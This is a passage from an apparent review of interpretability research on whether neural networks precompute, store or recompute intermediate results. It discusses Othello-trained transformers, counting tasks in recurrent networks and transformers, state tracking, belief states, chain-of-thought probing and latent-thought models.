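| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 | |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

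The compression test is strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one opening, and the network failed if it gave any move in them a probability of 1% or less after the other opening. An expert-trained network can therefore fail because it gives a low probability to a move that is legal but bad. The failures after detours are harder to explain this way. At a detour rate of 1%, more than half of all 60-move games would contain no detour, yet only 66% of games stayed legal. That means roughly three in four games with a detour included an illegal move.

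This is strong evidence of fragility, but only in the championship network. The network whose board Nanda and colleagues edited passed nearly every test. The two networks were trained on different numbers of games as well as different kinds, about 112,000 for the championship network and 20 million for the other.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found weaknesses in networks trained on random games too. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small number of labelled games, and examined its predictions for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to games that end in the same board, and should often give different labels to games that end in different boards. A pretrained transformer scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A transformer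 that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, so pretraining improved neither score.

In all five kinds of network tested, different boards were more likely to get the same label if they allowed the same next moves. A network trained to output the board itself often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the right legal moves.

The activations may still contain the missing squares. Some of the networks were recurrent, so to keep playing legally they had to carry whatever later moves depend on, including squares that didn't matter yet. The grouping by legal moves shows which information further training picks up most easily. The networks were also less accurate than the original one, and their top choice was a legal move in about 90% of Othello positions.

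Other evidence from the same year gives more support to the idea that these models represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and matched their internal features to the board layout without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier experiments. The match shows that the layout can be decoded, but the dispute is mostly about which squares the network represents reliably and how it uses them.

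### Squares that affect the next move

Rofin and colleagues explain both sides of this dispute with their three-part gradient. They call an occupied square *useful* in a given position if changing its disc's owner would change the set of legal moves, and *useless* otherwise. Useful squares get a direct training signal, while useless squares can get one only through later positions or shared weights. The network should therefore represent useless squares less well, but still better than chance.

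They trained a six-layer transformer on about five million random games. Linear probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. They then measured influence for the 16 central squares at every fourth move. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the totals over training:

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
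| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part clearly helps useful squares and has no detectable effect on useless ones. Judging by the interval midpoints, it accounts for the entire difference between the two. For useless squares, the shared part contributes nearly 90% of the total, the pre-cached part about 25%, and the direct part a slightly negative amount.

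This result counts against a simple version of the economic hypothesis. The network represents a disc's owner better when the disc affects the next move, even though working out the owner takes the same kind of computation either way. The training signal therefore matters even when the computation is about equally hard. The comparison doesn't control for difficulty exactly, since useful discs may have changed colour more or less often than useless ones. The experiment also used only one random start, so another network might give different totals.

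When Rofin and colleagues trained the same network myopically, training was much less stable, performance stayed lower, and probes recovered the board much less well. Pre-caching must therefore matter far more than the small pre-cached total for a single position suggests. That total may be small because of how the shared part is defined. If training at position 40 teaches the network to prepare a square for position 44, the same weights improve that square at position 20, and the improvement counts as shared there. In a game of 60 moves, most of the pre-caching signal could end up in the shared total for any given position.

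The tests by Li and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues can't show whether the network uses a useless square, because changing such a square shouldn't, by definition, affect the next move. To find out whether the network stores one, an experimenter would have to change the square at one position, leave the list of moves alone, and look for an effect several moves later, when the square has become useful. Rofin and colleagues used probes and gradients for Othello and didn't try such edits.

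### Children's stories and Gemma 2

Most text doesn't record moves on a board, so Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten random starts, the average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is far larger than the 0.12 for GPT-2 small in the previous section. It also seems to conflict with the finding that the gap grows with model size in Pythia. But the TinyStories networks were trained for only 1,000 steps, so some of their gap may come from myopic networks learning more slowly.

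The myopic networks still encoded basic syntax. Probes for the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical relations did about as well on them as on the ordinary networks. In the ordinary networks, the direct influence on these features was larger than the pre-cached influence at all four layers.

The results differed for one other feature, how far into the original story a token came. Each training text was a 64-token extract from a random place in a story, so the network couldn't count this distance from the start of the extract and had to infer it from the content. In the second and third layers, the pre-cached influence on this feature was larger than the direct influence.

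The contrast is weak evidence for the economic hypothesis because it rests on a single feature. Judging how far a story has progressed seems harder than recognising a noun, but nobody measured how much computation either takes. Story progress also helps predict every later token, whereas a word's part of speech matters mostly for the next few, and that difference alone could give story progress a stronger pre-cached signal.

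Training a large language model twice to measure influence would be too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, a released model from Google with about two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues used ablation on the finished network instead. They took its features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at a time. They set one feature to zero at the token where it was most active and measured how much the model's prediction changed there and at later positions. With d_j for the change at position j, they calculated

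$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i} d_j}{d_i}$$

A Q of 2 means that the effects on later predictions add up to twice the effect on the immediate one. Rofin and colleagues show that Q approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence near the end of training if the model fits its data very well. Q is useful for testing whether later predictions depend on what the model computed at an earlier token, but it doesn't show which signal created the feature.

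They kept the 14,565 features in layer 15 that had a noticeable effect. Q ranged from 0.002, for a feature about references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages, to more than 13,000, for one about class and method definitions in program code. Features related to code, mathematics and text structure were more common at both extremes. A very high Q may partly reflect a tiny immediate effect, because the formula divides by that effect. Still, it makes sense that a class definition matters more for the code below it than for the next symbol.

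A simple predictor can often guess tokens several places ahead from a language model's activations at one position. In tests by Rofin and colleagues, this *look-ahead* depended mainly on features that the model used for its immediate prediction, rather than on pre-cached ones. They trained linear maps to predict up to five tokens ahead, then measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions that the maps relied on most. Features with a high Q aligned less closely at every distance.

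Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about what makes look-ahead possible, but weaker evidence that Gemma computes little in advance for later tokens, because a linear map can use a feature only if that feature alone helps predict a future token. In the sine task, for example, the ordinary networks rely on pre-caching, yet a linear map from one position would predict the later answers badly because each stored sine is only one term of a sum.

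## Running totals in recurrent networks and recounting in transformers

A transformer that stores the sine of a number still has the number itself within reach. A recurrent network has no such fallback. Its hidden state h is all it keeps of the earlier inputs x, and every prediction x̂ comes from that state:

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = g(h_{t+1})$$

If a recurrent network reaches the same hidden state after two input histories, it will make the same predictions on the same later inputs. So if two histories require different answers after the same later inputs, an accurate network must reach a different state after each.

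In a counting task, a network reads some D tokens and a trigger T, then must produce one R for each D. The first token after the trigger should be R whether there were two D's or three, but a recurrent network must already be in a different state in each case, because its third prediction will have to differ. A transformer could have identical activations at the trigger in both cases, because later positions can attend to the D's and count them again.

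The argument is about what information a recurrent network must store, not how the network represents it. Two responses remain after three D's and one R, and also after five D's and three R's. The network could store the number remaining, the two counts separately, or a complicated encoding that no short algorithm describes. Because a recurrent network has to store this information however easy the counting is, the useful comparison is with a transformer on the same task.

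### A counting task for both architectures

Grant, Goodman and McClelland used this task in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. Each sequence has a start marker, between 1 and 20 D's, the trigger, the same number of R's and an end token. The networks learned only to predict the next token, and no token stood for a number. The main version has three kinds of D, which all count equally. In another version, the same token serves as both D and R, so only the trigger separates the two phases. A third version scatters "void" tokens among the D's, so the count can no longer be inferred from the length of the first phase.

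They compared three algorithms, shown here on three D's:

| | D | D | D | T | R | R | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-down: one count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Up-up: D's and R's so far | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Recount: value of each token | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The up-down algorithm stops when its count reaches zero in the response phase, and the up-up algorithm stops when its two counts are equal. The third algorithm adds up the values of all the tokens again at every step instead of keeping a count, and stops when the sum is zero.

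The recurrent networks were GRUs and LSTMs, two common designs that learn how much of the old state to keep at each step. Most had 128 dimensions. The main transformers had two layers with one attention head each. Grant, Goodman and McClelland trained five networks for each condition, from different random starts, and analysed those with more than 99% accuracy.

Training left out the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17, which appeared only in the evaluation. This rules out a network that memorises a separate response for each total. It is a milder test of counting than it may seem, because a network trained to count up to 5 already passes through 4, and training lacks only the case where the trigger comes after exactly four D's.

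### A count that can be swapped

To test whether the recurrent networks keep a count, Grant, Goodman and McClelland used DAS to swap a count from another sequence (the source) into the hidden state, then let the network continue. If the original sequence (the base) has two responses left and the source has five, the network should produce five more after the swap. A swap succeeded only if every later response and the end token were correct.

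They also searched over all invertible linear maps instead of only rotations. A rotation can separate two variables only if their directions are perpendicular, while an invertible linear map can also separate directions that meet at other angles.

| Network and version of the task | Map | Up-down: count | Up-up: number of D's | Up-up: number of R's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, three kinds of D | Rotation | 0.946 | 0.481 | 0.417 |
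| LSTM, three kinds of D | Rotation | 0.993 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| LSTM, three kinds of D | Linear | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| GRU, same token in both phases | Rotation | 0.370 | 0.250 | 0.402 |
| GRU, same token in both phases | Linear | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.981 |

In the main version, the rotations clearly support a single count that goes up and then down. This is strong evidence that the network stores the count, because the swap changes the hidden state at one moment and the whole remaining sequence follows the new value.

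When one token serves both phases, the GRU fits neither algorithm under a rotation but fits both under a linear map. One algorithm's count is the difference between the other's two counts, so a linear map can turn one description into the other, but only if the state contains enough information. In the earlier example, the history with three D's and one R and the history with five D's and three R's both leave two responses remaining. If we replace the number of D's with six, the up-up algorithm predicts five more responses in the first case and three in the second. A network that kept only the number remaining would be in the same state in both cases and couldn't give both answers. The GRU scores near 0.98, so its hidden state must carry more than the task requires.

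The LSTM trained on the main version shows the same ambiguity. Its rotation scores suggest that it normally uses the single count, and the linear map may be letting leftover information control the output, much as the diagonal patch did in the toy network with a dormant neuron. Linear maps don't fit every algorithm, however. As a check, Grant, Goodman and McClelland wrote an algorithm that moves along a scale from 0 to 20 in steps whose size depends on the total, so after four D's each response advances it by 5. With linear maps, this algorithm scored 72% on a GRU trained on the main version and 89% on one trained with the same token in both phases.

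In an LSTM with only 20 neurons, two neurons followed the count closely, but copying both from another sequence gave the predicted behaviour in only 39.9% of trials, and the errors showed no pattern such as being off by one. In a network of the same size, a single direction across all 20 neurons, found with a linear map, transferred the count with 82.6% accuracy.

GRUs of many widths could do the task, but rotations transferred the count more accurately in the wider ones. Grant, Goodman and McClelland suspect that the directions for different variables are more likely to be perpendicular in a larger space, which would let a rotation separate the count more cleanly from everything else. This explanation is more plausible than one in which narrow networks don't store a count, because any accurate recurrent network has to carry the number of responses left.

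The count also isn't quite like a variable in a program, because swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Small counts come up more often in training, since every long sequence passes through them, but nobody tested whether this explains the errors.

### Transformers that count again

In the two-layer transformers, Grant, Goodman and McClelland replaced the entire residual stream at a response token, after the first layer, with the vector from another sequence. After that point, information can move between positions only through the second layer's attention. If later tokens relied on a running count stored at that position, the swap should have made them follow the other sequence. Instead, behaviour was unchanged in 96.4% of trials, and in 94.9% in the version with void tokens. A DAS search for a count at the same site also did poorly, with an IIA of about 0.13.

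Changing the value of a single token worked much better. Swapping the direction in a token's input vector that made it count as +1 or −1 changed the number of responses as predicted, with an IIA of 0.800 on the main version. The IIA may fall short of 1 because some networks partly used position, since the trigger's place in the sequence reveals the number of D's. The paper's text reports 0.935 for the version with void tokens, which removes this cue, but one of its tables lists that figure under the version with one token for both phases.

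A one-layer transformer shows how a recount can work. Give every D the value +1 and every R the value −1, and let attention weight them equally. After n D's and m R's, the attention step returns

$$\frac{n - m}{n + m}$$

which is zero exactly when the network should stop. In a one-layer transformer without information about position, trained on a simplified task, Grant, Goodman and McClelland added or removed one token's contribution inside this average, and the end token moved as predicted every time. The method needs only one attention head, but the signal becomes weak for long sequences. With 20 D's and 19 R's, the average is 1/39.

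The experiment is good evidence that the networks don't pass an updated count from one response to the next, but it doesn't rule out a stored total of the D's in the two-layer networks. Such a network could count the D's once, at the trigger, and use that total at every response token in the second layer. The swaps covered only response tokens, and the search for a count also skipped the trigger. Swapping the trigger's vector after the first layer would settle this in the version with void tokens.

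### Does a running state need a layer per step?

Grant, Goodman and McClelland also prove that a transformer can't keep a step-by-step state without a layer for each step. They assume that position i can compute its state only from the finished state at position i − 1 and its own token:

$$s_i = g(s_{i-1}, x_i)$$

Before any attention, only position 0 has its state. Each layer can then produce the state at the next position, so producing the state at position t takes at least t layers. With 20 D's, the last response is at position 41, but the transformers had only two layers.

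The proof is correct under that assumption, but attention can reach back any distance in one layer, not just to the previous position, and a network may arrive at s without passing through all the earlier states. In the one-layer example, every position gets its total in a single step. A two-layer transformer could therefore compute a total at each position in the first layer and read an earlier one in the second. The proof alone doesn't rule this out for the trained networks, but the swaps show that they don't do it at response tokens. Doing so would gain them little, because each position can compute the total just as quickly by itself.

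*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows how far such shortcuts extend. Automata are systems with a finite number of states in which each input determines how the state changes, such as a light switch with the inputs "toggle" and "leave alone". For the switch, one layer is enough for a sequence of any fixed length, because attention can count all the toggles at once and the MLP can then compute whether the count is odd.

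For other automata, the network can combine the changes that inputs make instead of tracking each state. Suppose each input rearranges some cups. The network can merge inputs 1 and 2 into one rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4 into another, and then merge the two results, without knowing where any cup started. Each layer doubles the number of inputs that a position covers, so 100 inputs take seven layers. Liu and colleagues prove that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Many have one whose depth doesn't grow at all. Rearrangements of five objects are an exception, unless two classes of computation turn out to be equal, which is widely doubted.

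Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences, though training was unstable and the more complex automata needed more layers. Gradient descent can therefore find shallow solutions, but the researchers didn't establish which solution most of the networks had learned.

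Transformers' mistakes on the light-switch task suggest that they count the toggles. Their accuracy fell when the number of toggles was rare in training, as it would if they had learned whether a count was odd only for familiar counts. An LSTM can flip one bit at each toggle without counting, and in the experiments it remained accurate on unusual and longer sequences. The two architectures thus seem to use different intermediate results, and the transformer's method makes it less reliable outside its training data.

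### Interventions on state tracking

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines the internal computations of transformers that had learned to track rearrangements of three or five objects. Most of its experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, trained further on sequences of 100 rearrangements to predict the objects' order after each one.

Their main intervention used pairs of sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement. They ran the altered sequence, but replaced the activations at the first few positions of one layer with those from the original. They then checked whether the final answer changed back. The number of positions they had to restore shows how far the information about the first input has travelled. For a sequence of eight inputs, two possible algorithms predict the following:

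| Restored after layer | Positions needed if states follow one by one | Positions needed if stretches double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 1–8 |

The trained networks matched the doubling pattern, and Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. Probes for the current order also fit this pattern, because they worked for much longer sequences at each deeper layer.

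After layer 2 in this scheme, the fourth position holds the combined effect of inputs 1 to 4, and the eighth holds the combined effect of inputs 5 to 8. In layer 3, the eighth position reads the fourth position's result. So the network stores and reuses results without passing a state from each position to the next. The fourth position's result is a breadcrumb, because that position needs it for its own answer anyway.

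The doubling scheme also repeats a lot of work, because neighbouring positions combine overlapping stretches. For 100 inputs, it takes 573 combinations over all positions, compared with 99 for following the states one by one, but it needs 7 layers instead of 99. Depth is scarce in a transformer and the loss doesn't penalise repeated work, so the economic hypothesis would predict this trade if "cost" means layers, but its prediction is wrong if "cost" means total operations.

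Some networks also used *parity* as an intermediate result. The parity of a rearrangement is whether it is made up of an even or odd number of swaps of two objects, and finding it takes only one count. In these networks, probes could detect parity in early layers, and some attention heads picked out the odd rearrangements. Restoring activations in the middle layers often gave an answer with the wrong parity, because the last position had already received the parity of the altered sequence.

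Some networks therefore used parity causally, while it was apparently absent from others that solved the same task. Sometimes the networks differed only in the order of their training data. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods. Pythia models tended to use parity when trained from scratch and to solve the task without it after ordinary language training, and the number of parameters made little difference. Li and colleagues could also influence which method a network learned. Networks that first learned to predict parity went on to use it, while small transformers first trained on artificial documents with topics never did.

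These results fit poorly with a hypothesis based on the amount of computation needed to run a network. Parity is easy to compute, but the networks that used it generally did worse on longer sequences. They had learned parity first and the full order later, so parity seems to have become part of the solution because it was easy to learn and reduced the error early in training. Li and colleagues caution that their patterns are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, so the real mechanisms may be messier.

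A better test of whether the amount of computation affects reuse would vary the depth that a state requires. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to do this. Its proof concerns problems in which each component's state determines the next one's inputs, and its construction gives each component its own block of layers. An experimenter could add components while keeping the sequence length fixed, then see whether networks reuse more results from earlier positions.

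### Belief states

In the tasks so far, the inputs determine the state exactly. Often a predictor can only assign probabilities to the possible states. Suppose a process repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, and we start to watch at an unknown moment. If we see a 1, the chance is two thirds that it was the fixed 1 and one third that it was the random bit. If we then see another 1, the second must be the random bit, and the next symbol is certain to be 0. These probabilities form a *belief state*, and each symbol x updates it by

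$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The vector η lists the probability of each hidden state. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chances of moving between hidden states while producing x, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict such processes, then used linear regression to read the belief state from the activations. For Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal, and a projection of the final layer reproduced it closely. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, so it wasn't just an artifact of the regression.

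A second process produces two random bits and then a bit that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later bits. No single layer represented these states well, but the layers together did. Distances between the representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

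The network may keep these distinctions because it stores beliefs for later positions, but they could also result from circuit sharing. Shai and colleagues explain that a network that discarded the distinctions would lose the ability to predict the future well. This follows for a recurrent network from the argument at the start of this section but, as they acknowledge, not for a transformer, because a later position can consult the earlier bits again. They didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs to make updates.

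A later study gives a clear answer for one small network. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, took apart a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Its attention starts from no knowledge and adds a separate correction for each earlier token:

$$\bar r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\pi\,T^{|z_s}\,T^{\,d-s} - \pi\right)$$

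Here π is the belief before any token, $T^{|z_s}$ adds the evidence from token s, and $T^{d-s}$ reduces the effect of that evidence with each later step. For one setting of the process, each step back multiplies the weight by 0.55, so a token five steps earlier has about a twentieth of the current token's weight. The trained attention weights followed this pattern closely and hardly depended on which tokens appeared.

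The sum isn't the exact belief because it treats each token separately, while the exact update depends on how the tokens combine. The fractal after attention therefore has a different shape, which the MLP brings close to the correct one. Every position has to rebuild its belief from the tokens this way, because a single attention layer can read only the inputs, not beliefs computed at other positions. In a deeper transformer, later positions could read an earlier position's belief. To test whether they do, an experimenter could change the belief at one position, leave the tokens alone, and check the predictions several steps later.

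### Written results as an external store

Once a language model has written out an intermediate result, it can read that result during a full pass through its layers for the next token, so it no longer needs a separate layer for each step. To replace the shortcuts with the step-by-step solution, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out each state and biased their attention towards recent tokens. The networks learned that solution, and on the light-switch task they stayed accurate on unusual counts and longer sequences, as the LSTM did.

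When a model writes out its steps, we can also compare memory with recomputation. The model could compute the intermediate results before it starts writing and copy them down later, or it could compute them as it writes. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this on problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. Three worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to write out the steps. The experiments were mainly meant to show whether written reasoning reflects how the model gets its answer, but they also bear on storage.

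They trained a probe for each variable at every layer and token of Qwen2.5-7B. While the model read the problem, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time, and the best probe for A 17.9%. Once the model was writing, probes could read both variables almost perfectly. When a problem stated B = 2, a probe could read B perfectly from the start. Eight other models showed the same general pattern on these problems, with probes for B at most 67% accurate before the models began writing.

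The score of 50.5% does not rule out a partial early result, so Kudo and colleagues also patched activations. They held the written text fixed and replaced the activations of four layers at a time, over one whole equation, with activations from a different problem. Patching the equation B = 2 + 3 in the model's own written steps changed the value it was about to write for B, while patching the same equation in the original problem had almost no effect. Later steps likewise depended on the most recent place where the needed number appeared. In several other model families, the original problem had a weak effect on the value of B.

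So Qwen mostly computes B when it is about to write it, and later reads it from the text. This agrees with Merin's finding that the same model doesn't carry such a sum forward when it has to answer directly. But the patches covered only four layers and one equation at a time, so a copy elsewhere could have hidden the effect of an early result. The worked examples also prompted the model to write the steps down. A model that can copy out and solve each equation later gains little by solving it early, and these sums are easy enough to redo.

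One set of problems included an equation that the answer didn't need, such as C = 4 + 5. No probe could read C with more than 44% accuracy at any point, although the sum is no harder than 2 + 3. Before the model began writing, probes could read B only slightly better, with 48% accuracy. The difference became large only after that, when the model wrote out B and left out C.

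## Cheap steps inside a single pass

A language model that writes out its steps can put off an easy sum until it needs the result. A network that answers in a single pass through its layers can't do that, but it may be able to produce the answer without computing the easy step.

The usual test case is *hierarchical equality*. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is

$$(a = b) = (c = d)$$

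The network should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, and A, B, C, C is false. Psychologists use the task to study reasoning about relations. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) used it in a dispute over whether standard networks can learn "same" and "different" for objects they have never seen, and attributed earlier failures to particular ways of representing the objects.

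### Two solutions of the same size

Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, a programming tutorial, sets the weights of a small network by hand so that it forms both inner comparisons. In a cut-down version where each object is a single number, the first layer compares a and b with the same two neurons as the earlier hand-built example, max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), and has two more for c and d. The first two add up to the distance u = |a − b|, and the last two to v = |c − d|. The second layer computes max(0, u − v), max(0, v − u), u and v, and the network answers "false" when

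$$|u - v| - 0.999999\,(u + v) > 0$$

If the factor were exactly 1, the left side would equal −2 times the smaller distance, which is zero whenever at least one pair matches. The slightly smaller factor adds a tiny positive amount if the other pair doesn't match. The network therefore outputs "false" only when exactly one pair matches. Swapping the first two neurons between inputs replaces the first comparison and leaves the second unchanged, as the two-comparison algorithm requires.

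A network can also solve the task without separate comparisons. Write x = a − b and y = c − d, and let the first layer mix the two pairs:

$$m_1 = |x + y|, \qquad m_2 = |x - y|$$

| a, b, c, d | u, v | m₁, m₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | true |
| 1, 1, 5, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 3 | false |
| 5, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | false |
| 5, 2, 4, 3 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | true |

Here the answer is "false" exactly when m₁ and m₂ are equal and not zero. The second and third inputs give the same m₁ and m₂, so these values don't determine which pair matched, and the later steps receive nothing that represents a = b. Both designs need four neurons in the first layer and four in the second, so the number of layers or neurons gives no reason to expect one over the other.

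### What searches found in trained networks

Geiger and colleagues trained three-layer networks with 16 or 32 neurons per layer, which solved the task perfectly even for new objects. They then looked for both comparisons at once in each layer. One search assigned each comparison to a block of neighbouring neurons and tried many such blocks. The other was DAS. The table gives the IIA, for which chance is about 0.5:

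| Search | Dimensions per comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best blocks of neurons | | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons closest to the DAS directions | | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DAS, 16 neurons | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 16 neurons | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 16 neurons | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| DAS, 32 neurons | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| DAS, 32 neurons | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

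A search over neurons alone would have suggested that the network skips the comparisons. It also missed the best group of neurons, since those closest to the DAS directions did better than any block.

Two controls support the DAS result. Geiger and colleagues tested whether the directions for a = b also contain the identity of the first object. The IIA was about 0.5, so these directions don't simply carry the object forward. In untrained networks, DAS could raise the IIA only when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, so the search's flexibility doesn't explain a perfect score with 16 neurons.

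This is good evidence that a network can form an easy step even though an equally small solution skips it, but it comes from very few networks, and another network might have learned the mixed solution. The scores are also the best of three searches on the same trained network, measured on the same swaps used for the search.

The comparisons also don't last long. In the 16-neuron network, IIA is close to chance by the second layer, probably because the network has already begun to combine them. The layer where this happens seems to vary, since the similar network that Sutter and colleagues studied still had high scores for rotations in its second layer. The 16-neuron network forms each comparison once and uses it straight away, so we can't learn much from this experiment about whether it would keep an easily computed result for repeated use.

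### An informal search that failed

One person reported on an online forum that their home-made version of DAS hadn't worked on this task. The network had three layers and took objects of four numbers each, and the search looked for a four-dimensional representation of each comparison. They wondered whether the network was skipping the comparisons, but also suspected that the search was at fault. With a different activation function, the search failed even on the input, where the difference between a and b is certainly present as four numbers.

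A designer of DAS replied that the comparisons could be separated, but only by giving each one 8 of the 16 dimensions. The post includes this advice but doesn't describe a new attempt.

For objects of four numbers, the hand-built design needs eight neurons per comparison, because each number takes one neuron for positive differences and one for negative ones. But the next layer reads only the sum of those eight neurons, so swapping the single direction along which they all rise together would replace the comparison. In the published results, one dimension is also enough for most of the score, and two are enough for 0.97. A subspace that was too small is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the failure. The home-made search also didn't keep its directions perpendicular, and it may not have found the best ones. The method in *Interpretability at Scale* would at least remove the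 need to guess the number of dimensions.

### Steps that are never written down

Hierarchical equality has only one level of inner steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied longer chains in which every step is the same operation:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

In a two-step problem with inputs 3, 4, 5, the intermediate result is s₂ = 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the answer is s₃ = 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which wraps around to 16.

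The small transformers in this study, usually with three layers, were trained by a method called CODI, which teaches the same network to work in two modes. As a "teacher", it writes out every state before the answer. As a "student", it produces six vectors, called *latent thoughts*, between a start marker and an end marker, and then gives the answer. The student thus gets extra computation without writing any text. Training pushes the student to give the correct answer and to make its activations just before the answer resemble the teacher's.

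On two-step problems, linear probes could read s₂ almost perfectly from all six thoughts. Liang and Pan took pairs of problems with the same last input but different values of s₂, and copied the activations at one position from one problem into the other. In a separate test, they stopped the answer position from reading the two markers and the six thoughts, which cut accuracy from 100% to 3.8%. They then restored one position at a time.

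| Position | Swap gives the other problem's answer | Accuracy with only this position restored |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

A swap at the start marker works because the thoughts build on it, even though the answer position gets almost nothing from it directly. A swap at thought 5 does almost nothing, even though that thought alone supports 47% accuracy. This is probably because the earlier thoughts still hold the original s₂ and the answer position mostly reads those. The swaps would also work if the thoughts carried x₁ and x₂ separately. But a linear probe can't easily multiply two separate inputs and reduce the result modulo 50, so the student probably computes s₂ itself, stores it and reads it later.

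The last input, x₃, takes a different route. When Liang and Pan changed it, restoring the original activations at the thoughts recovered none of the answers, while restoring them at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of them.

With longer chains, fewer of the intermediate results can be found:

| Steps | States decodable before the answer | What patching shows |
|---|---|---|
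| 2 | s₂ | s₂ matters at the start marker and in the early thoughts; x₃ goes directly to the answer |
| 3 | s₂ early, s₃ near the end marker | x₁ and x₂ matter in the early thoughts, x₃ mostly at the end marker, and x₄ at the answer |
| 4 to 31 | Only the last state before the answer, or the last two | Earlier inputs matter at some thoughts, usually more the later they come; the last input goes directly to the answer |

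Most networks trained on three-step problems showed both states, but some showed only s₃. In a seven-step problem, s₆ could appear in the early thoughts and s₇ in the later ones, but s₂ to s₅ didn't appear in the thoughts or at the input positions. The evidence that the network skipped these states comes from decoding. The patches on long chains restored the effects of particular inputs, so they can't rule out that the network stored an early state in a form the probes missed.

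Adding thoughts or layers didn't bring the missing steps back. With 31 steps, Liang and Pan tried 1 to 20 thoughts and two to seven layers, and the network still mainly showed the last one or two states.

### Why the early states disappear

Every step in the chain has the same form, so the difficulty of a single step can't explain why the last state appears and an early one doesn't. A rule based on the length of the whole derivation would fit better, because the last state takes longer to derive from the raw inputs. But Liang and Pan found that the result also depends on how much of the past the answer requires.

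Some multipliers erase information. With x = 10, state 3 leads to 31, and state 8 leads to 81, which wraps around to 31 as well. The 50 possible states shrink to five, and no later step can separate states that have merged. In general, a step merges d states into one, where d is the greatest common divisor of the multiplier and 50. Information is lost for 29 of the multipliers from 1 to 49. A network can therefore often compute a late state from a rough summary of the past and the last few inputs, without computing each earlier state in turn.

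If the modulus is prime, no multiplier erases anything, and the last state before the answer stopped being decodable too. This could look like a network that skips every step, but mostly the network was failing. Across problems with up to 32 inputs, CODI networks had these accuracies:

| Modulus | Network that writes out the states | CODI | No written or latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 9% | 5% |
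| 46 | 94% | 17% | 6% |
| 48 | 100% | 91% | 46% |
| 50 | 100% | 44% | 26% |

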